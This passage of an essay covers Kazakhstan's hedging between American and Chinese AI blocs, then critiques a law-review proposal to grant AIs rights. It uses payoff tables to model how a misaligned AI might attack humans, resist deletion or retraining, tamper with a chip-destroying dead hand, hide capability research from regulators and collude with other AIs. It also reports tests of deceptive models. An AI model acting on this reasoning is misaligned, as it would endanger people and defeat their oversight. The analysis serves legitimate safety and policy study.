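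Leicht also describes a world in which the United States guards its best models while China gives its own away to win allies and customers. This is closest to the situation in 2026, and he thinks it gives middle powers their hardest choice. Chinese technology would be cheaper, but a country that relied on it might suddenly need the American systems it had given up. Hedging looks attractive because it postpones the choice. It would be less attractive if China also restricted its best models, and Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of them.

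Kuik similarly thought small states could hedge only when they faced no immediate threat, no ideological divide forced them into a camp, and the great powers were not in all-out rivalry. Moderate rivalry can help them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Beijing needs to court other countries because Washington already has a strong network of allies, and that this gives "swing countries" some power. As the rivalry intensifies, each superpower has more reason to want such a country on its side and to insist that it not work with the other.

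### Kazakhstan since October 2026

Kazakhstan has continued to pursue AI projects with the American side. On 2 October two Kazakh telecoms companies and Firebird's local subsidiary signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, and Madiyev said he planned to bring 186 megawatts into use in 2027. RUSI reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan still belonged to both groupings.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, met Kazakhstan's foreign minister in Samarkand that month. According to Qazinform's *Foreign media on Kazakhstan*, he reaffirmed American interest in cooperating on communications infrastructure, energy and natural resources. Qazinform's summary of the American account does not mention WAICO. American officials may have raised the matter privately, or they may have decided that Kazakh minerals and goodwill mattered more than a public rebuke. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh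 diplomat, still considers her country to be in a "very precarious spot".

Singapore could make that position safer by joining WAICO, which it says it is considering. It was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, so the United States would have to either exclude a close partner in advanced technology or accept that its partners can belong to both groups.

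## Humans facing a misaligned AI more capable than themselves

Kazakhstan can hedge because two rival governments want what it has. Humanity might have no second power to turn to if its rival were a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who made it or live with it. Suppose a company builds such an AI that plans better than any human opponent and anticipates whatever governments try against it. People could not match its abilities in time, and they would struggle to hide their plans from a system that could break into their networks.

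In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, legal scholar Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) class today's AI as low-power, meaning that humans can reliably control it however much its goals differ from theirs. But their example is GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could switch off instantly, so it is weak evidence about the newest AI agents. They also cite tests in which existing models deceived people when deception served the goals in their instructions. In a 2023 survey they quote, thousands of AI researchers gave about a 19 percent chance that humans will lose control of future AI, with extinction or a similarly bad result.

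Their own argument concerns moderate-power AI, which could do catastrophic harm but would run real risks in an all-out conflict. They think even a superintelligence might count as moderate-power if it still needed something from humans. A high-power AI could overwhelm humanity while losing almost nothing, and they accept that no law would restrain it.

### Why each side would attack

The model treats humans as one player and AIs as another, much as models of war treat each country as a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AIs, since millions of copies with the same goal could act as one.

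Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that built it, which may retrain or delete it at will. The company has good reason to do so if the AI is misaligned, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A deleted AI cannot pursue its goals, so the AI has reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the company. The company benefits from shutting the AI down but bears only part of the danger of retaliation, which everyone shares.

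Each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

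The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that the winner takes over the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and the only danger would be mistrust. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might look like that, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

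### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects deletion and a court could do nothing worse to it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt the value of a bare right not to be deleted or retrained, because humans could still make the AI work for them all the time. In their example, if humans do this under such a right and the AI obeys, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Neither would gain by changing course, because the AI would get only 1,000 from fighting and humans only 3,000 from leaving it alone.

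A small change in the payoffs undoes the result. If a surprise attack on the AI were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep 3,000 for themselves. Humans also lose whatever the right gives the AI, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right eventually.

The article proposes giving AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner would leave nobody to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use as it liked in return for a new vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, they could take the vaccine and withhold the computing power. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would discourage people from extorting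 or destroying it.

In the model, each side gains 3 from each bargain, far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack ends trade. If the two sides keep trading instead, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 bargains.

This sum doesn't account for the chance that trade might end, or that the AI might value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each bargain were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per bargain. With thousands of bargains a day, that condition is easy to meet. With one a day, even a perfectly patient AI would have to put the chance of trade collapsing within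 a year below about 20 percent.

The article also cites evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had roughly equal abilities and could keep offering each other something. An AI that kept improving might not need human partners for long.

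### When the human contribution shrinks

The original table can show when trade stops keeping the peace. In peace, each side keeps its own resources, worth 3,000, and also gains from trade. The sum of 1,667 bargains leaves out those resources, so it understates the case for peace. Suppose the AI values each year's gains 10 percent less than the previous year's. A steady gain of 300 a year from trading with humans is then worth 3,000 in total, so peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, while a surprise attack is still worth 5,000.

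The AI also has to consider that humans might attack. If it keeps the peace and they attack, it gets nothing, whereas it gets 1,000 if both attack. The last column below gives the chance of a human attack above which the AI does better to attack as well:

| AI's yearly gain from trade | Value of peace to the AI | Value of a surprise attack | Chance of human attack above which the AI attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
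| 400 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 67 percent |
| 300 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 50 percent |
| 250 | 5,500 | 5,000 | 33 percent |
| 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Any chance at all |
| 100 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Attacks regardless |

Peace stops being the AI's best choice when its gain from trade falls below 200 a year, but peace becomes fragile well before that. At 400 a year, the AI would hold back even if it thought humans were slightly more likely than not to attack. At 250, it would attack if it thought there was a one-in-three chance that humans would.

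The threshold would rise as the AI grew stronger. An AI that could seize everything undamaged would gain all 6,000 that the two sides hold, so trade would have to bring it at least 300 a year.

A decline that both sides can foresee is even more dangerous. Suppose the AI gains 300 from trade this year and the gain falls by 20 percent a year, to 240 next year and 192 the year after, when attacking becomes the better choice. Humans who saw this coming would want to shut the AI down next year, and an AI that expected the shutdown would want to attack now. The same reasoning can lead a state to launch a preventive attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace through trade requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

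A similar pattern appears between an AI and the company that built it in an extension of their model, posted online. While the AI depends on the company's chips and engineers, a successful attack is worth 1,500 to it and cooperation 4,000. Once it can get support elsewhere, the value of a successful attack rises to 5,000, so both sides attack. The extension also suggests that moderate economic ties with humanity would not prevent war. The AI holds back only in a version where it relies heavily on people to build and maintain its data centres.

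### What humans could sell

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we couldn't do better or simply take. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could do many jobs that people find difficult, and we would gladly give them something in return for staying out of our houses. We don't make these trades because we can't communicate with ants. An AI could talk to us, so the comparison fails on the most important point. But Grace also expects that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk.

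Two parties that can communicate will not necessarily bargain. People don't negotiate with dogs, even though dogs follow instructions and understand rewards. Instead, they breed dogs that will work for a biscuit. An AI with enough control over people might treat them the same way, or build machines to do their work.

Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI trying to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling repair robots would take computing power it could use to find primes.

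Hiring people makes sense for an AI only if they do not use up whatever it is short of. An AI short of chips might hire people, because they do not need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would save some by doing the work itself. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. If a robot can do a technician's daily work for $20, an AI would not pay a human more than that to do it. If AIs had bid up the price of land and energy until a day's food and heating cost $50, the technician could find a job and still be unable to afford them.

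An AI would pay people high wages to maintain its chips only if robots could not do the repairs cheaply. The article offers the hope that people would become very rich because working chips would be so valuable to an AI, but this confuses the value of a repair with the lowest price of getting it done. Water is more valuable than almost anything else people buy, but it is cheap wherever it is plentiful.

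Humans might instead live off income from their property. They own nearly all the world's land, mines and chip factories, and could rent these to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think that selling resources would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Renting could keep it longer, but the AIs would have to keep paying for property they were strong enough to seize.

### Taking instead of trading

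An AI might prefer to take what humans own, even if war would be wasteful. In the article's example, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

A stronger AI could demand a much larger share. If it had a 95 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 5 percent of resources, it could expect about 90 percent of them from fighting, so humans could keep at most about 10 percent in a bargain. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 percent, humans could keep only about 2 percent. A small share of a vastly richer world might still be more than people have now. But each concession would also weaken humans before the next negotiation. Given the commitment problem, even a generous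 first offer would provide little reassurance.

Another danger, hidden by treating all AIs as one player, is that one group of them might profit from robbing humans even if AIs as a whole would lose by it. A footnote in the article describes how the Portuguese Inquisition similarly profited by seizing the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. The seizures damaged Portugal's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition kept the money and other people bore much of the loss.

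Courts could do little on their own to restrain an AI that could defeat the police. It would obey a ruling only as long as future trade was worth more to it than disobedience. Salib and Goldstein agree that law cannot create peace if trade is no longer worthwhile, but they think it can help to coordinate expectations. Even when both sides would gain most from peace, each will attack if it expects the other to. Humans could show that they intended to trade by giving AIs legal rights, and a long record of honoured contracts would make this more believable.

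They also point out that corporations have goals of their own and still live under contract law. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a corporation cannot act without people, whom the state can fine or imprison. But AIs might still have a reason to support the courts. If their goals differed from one another's, they would need someone to settle their disputes, and a court that let one AI seize a human's land might make other AIs' property less secure. Humans would lose this protection if the AIs set up separate courts that recognised only AIs' property.

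### Rights that make AIs stronger

An AI that can own property can use it to gain power. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent as much wealth as humans, and their wealth grows by 30 percent a year while human wealth grows by 3 percent. The AIs would catch up in about 20 years without breaking any contracts. People might sell them land, factories and political influence through deals that were each reasonable, and realize too late that they had little left to negotiate with.

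Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could turn a moderate-power AI into a high-power one. They would therefore deny AIs privacy rights and any right to copy themselves freely or improve their own abilities. They also suggest banning AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and requiring AIs to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it. The penalty would depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence might do no immediate harm.

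These rules would be hardest to enforce against the AIs they are mainly meant to govern. A regulator can check a company's accounts because accountants understand them, but such an AI might be able to disguise research into its own abilities as ordinary work for a customer. Disclosure would then help only if the regulator had a trustworthy AI to read the records.

The article argues that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because in its model a moderate-power AI without rights is practically certain to end up fighting humans. If humans had an even chance of winning that fight, they would keep control half the time. Rights would then be worth granting if they kept the peace more than half the time, even if humans lost every war that broke out anyway. But if war without rights were only 40 percent likely, humans with the same odds of winning would keep control 80 percent of the time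 without granting rights, and rights would have to raise that figure to be worth granting. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on the original prisoner's dilemma, which makes war without rights nearly certain.

### Threats that would harm both sides

Humans could also make an attack less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI seized power. They think this would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

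In the reworked table, attack is worth 1,000 more than peace to an AI that gains 100 a year from trade. A dead hand that destroyed resources worth 3,000 to the AI would deter it if the AI thought the system had more than a one-in-three chance of working. The threat would not have to be certain, as Gallois argued about the French bomb. It would also be more credible than a French nuclear strike, because carrying it out would not be suicide. But carrying it out would do more damage to humans as hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on AI chips.

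A more capable AI could prepare for the threat by stockpiling chips, building factories in secret or tampering with the trigger, and it would have a strong reason to do so before it showed any hostility. If it cut the chance that the dead hand in the example would work from one-half to one-quarter, the threat would no longer deter it. A false alarm could also wreck the chip industry needlessly.

The article also recommends an off-switch for dangerous AIs, and notes that even an unreliable one would make war less attractive to them. But shutting an AI down counts as a human attack in the article's model, so a switch that worked well would give the AI more reason to strike first, especially if it thought humans were likely to use it. A dead hand that could go off only after a takeover would be more like a second strike. An AI that meant to keep the peace would have much less to fear from it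 than from a switch that officials could use at any time.

### Allies among other AIs

Humans would have more options if they faced several AIs with different goals. They could offer one of them computing power and legal protection in return for help against the others. Salib and Goldstein point out that rival groups of people might each build an AI to serve their own interests, and that these AIs would then be in conflict too. An AI might also fear a newer rival more than it feared humans, and want help from human factories and engineers.

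The value of human support would depend on how evenly matched the AIs were. Suppose two AIs have 45 units of power each and humans have 10. Humans can decide the outcome, so both AIs have reason to seek their support. If the AIs' power shifts to 55 and 35, humans can no longer decide the outcome, because joining the weaker AI brings its side to only 45. As human power shrinks, the AIs have to be more closely matched for human help to matter.

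The two AIs might also make a deal to divide what humans own. If they could inspect each other's code, they might trust each other more easily than they would trust a government that could change at the next election. Even if humans picked the winning side, they would be making the Vassal's Wager with an ally that had never shared their goals. An alliance would be safer if it left several AIs in place, each with a reason to stop any other from taking everything.

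A single AI may also win before others are ready. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might draw investment away from competitors, leaving only one important AI. Governments that wanted AI allies later would have to keep several independent developers going now, although having more developers would also make it more likely that one of them builds something dangerous.

### Agreements made while humans hold power

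One advantage of making agreements early is that humans can still refuse them. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs private rights as soon as the AIs could use them sensibly, and no later than the arrival of moderate-power systems. Humans could still make these weaker AIs work for nothing, so sharing gains they could have kept would be a sign of good faith. A later and more dangerous AI would then have less reason to expect humans to attack it.

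The article weakens this argument when it addresses the worry that humans could not take the rights back if the plan went wrong. It says that people would quickly unite to override those rights after a frightening incident. This is reassuring for humans, but a capable AI would notice that it could lose its rights because of something another AI had done. An early promise would be more convincing if the law limited which AIs could lose their rights and for what.

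Individual deals could start sooner. For example, a company might promise an AI computing power for its own projects if the AI admitted that its goals differed from the company's. Suppose the AI thinks an attempt to seize power would have a 10 percent chance of success, and it values success at 5,000 and failure at nothing. The attempt is worth 500 to it. If the company offers computing power that the AI values at 1,000, the AI does better to accept as long as it thinks the company is more than 50 percent likely to keep its promise. If the company waits until the AI's chance of success is 40 percent, the attempt is worth 2,000, and the AI does better to refuse the same offer even if it is certain the company would keep its promise.

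The AI would have good reason to doubt the company's word, because no court would enforce the deal today. A company could make its promise more credible by giving the computing power to an independent trustee before the AI revealed anything. Humans would have the same trouble trusting an AI's promise to behave well later. The safest deals are therefore those that both sides carry out while humans are still in control.

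Such a deal would not bind a successor with different goals, and companies replace their models often. Forethought's idea of a superintelligence built to respect other countries would not solve this either, since a misaligned AI did not turn out as its makers intended. A record of kept promises could still influence later AIs, as a state's reputation for restraint influences other states.

The online extension of the model describes a longer agreement between an AI and a government. The government would increase the AI's computing power in stages as it complied, and either side could disable the newest portion if the other cheated. The AI would get a minority voice in politics, and people would keep doing some essential maintenance work. The extension calls this the only stable outcome, but mutual attack is also stable under its payoffs, because a side that expects an attack gains nothing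 by cooperating alone.

The extension also acknowledges that governments can break such promises and that better robots could take over the maintenance. An AI that expected those robots within five years could accept the agreement and collect its computing power at each stage while it waited for them.
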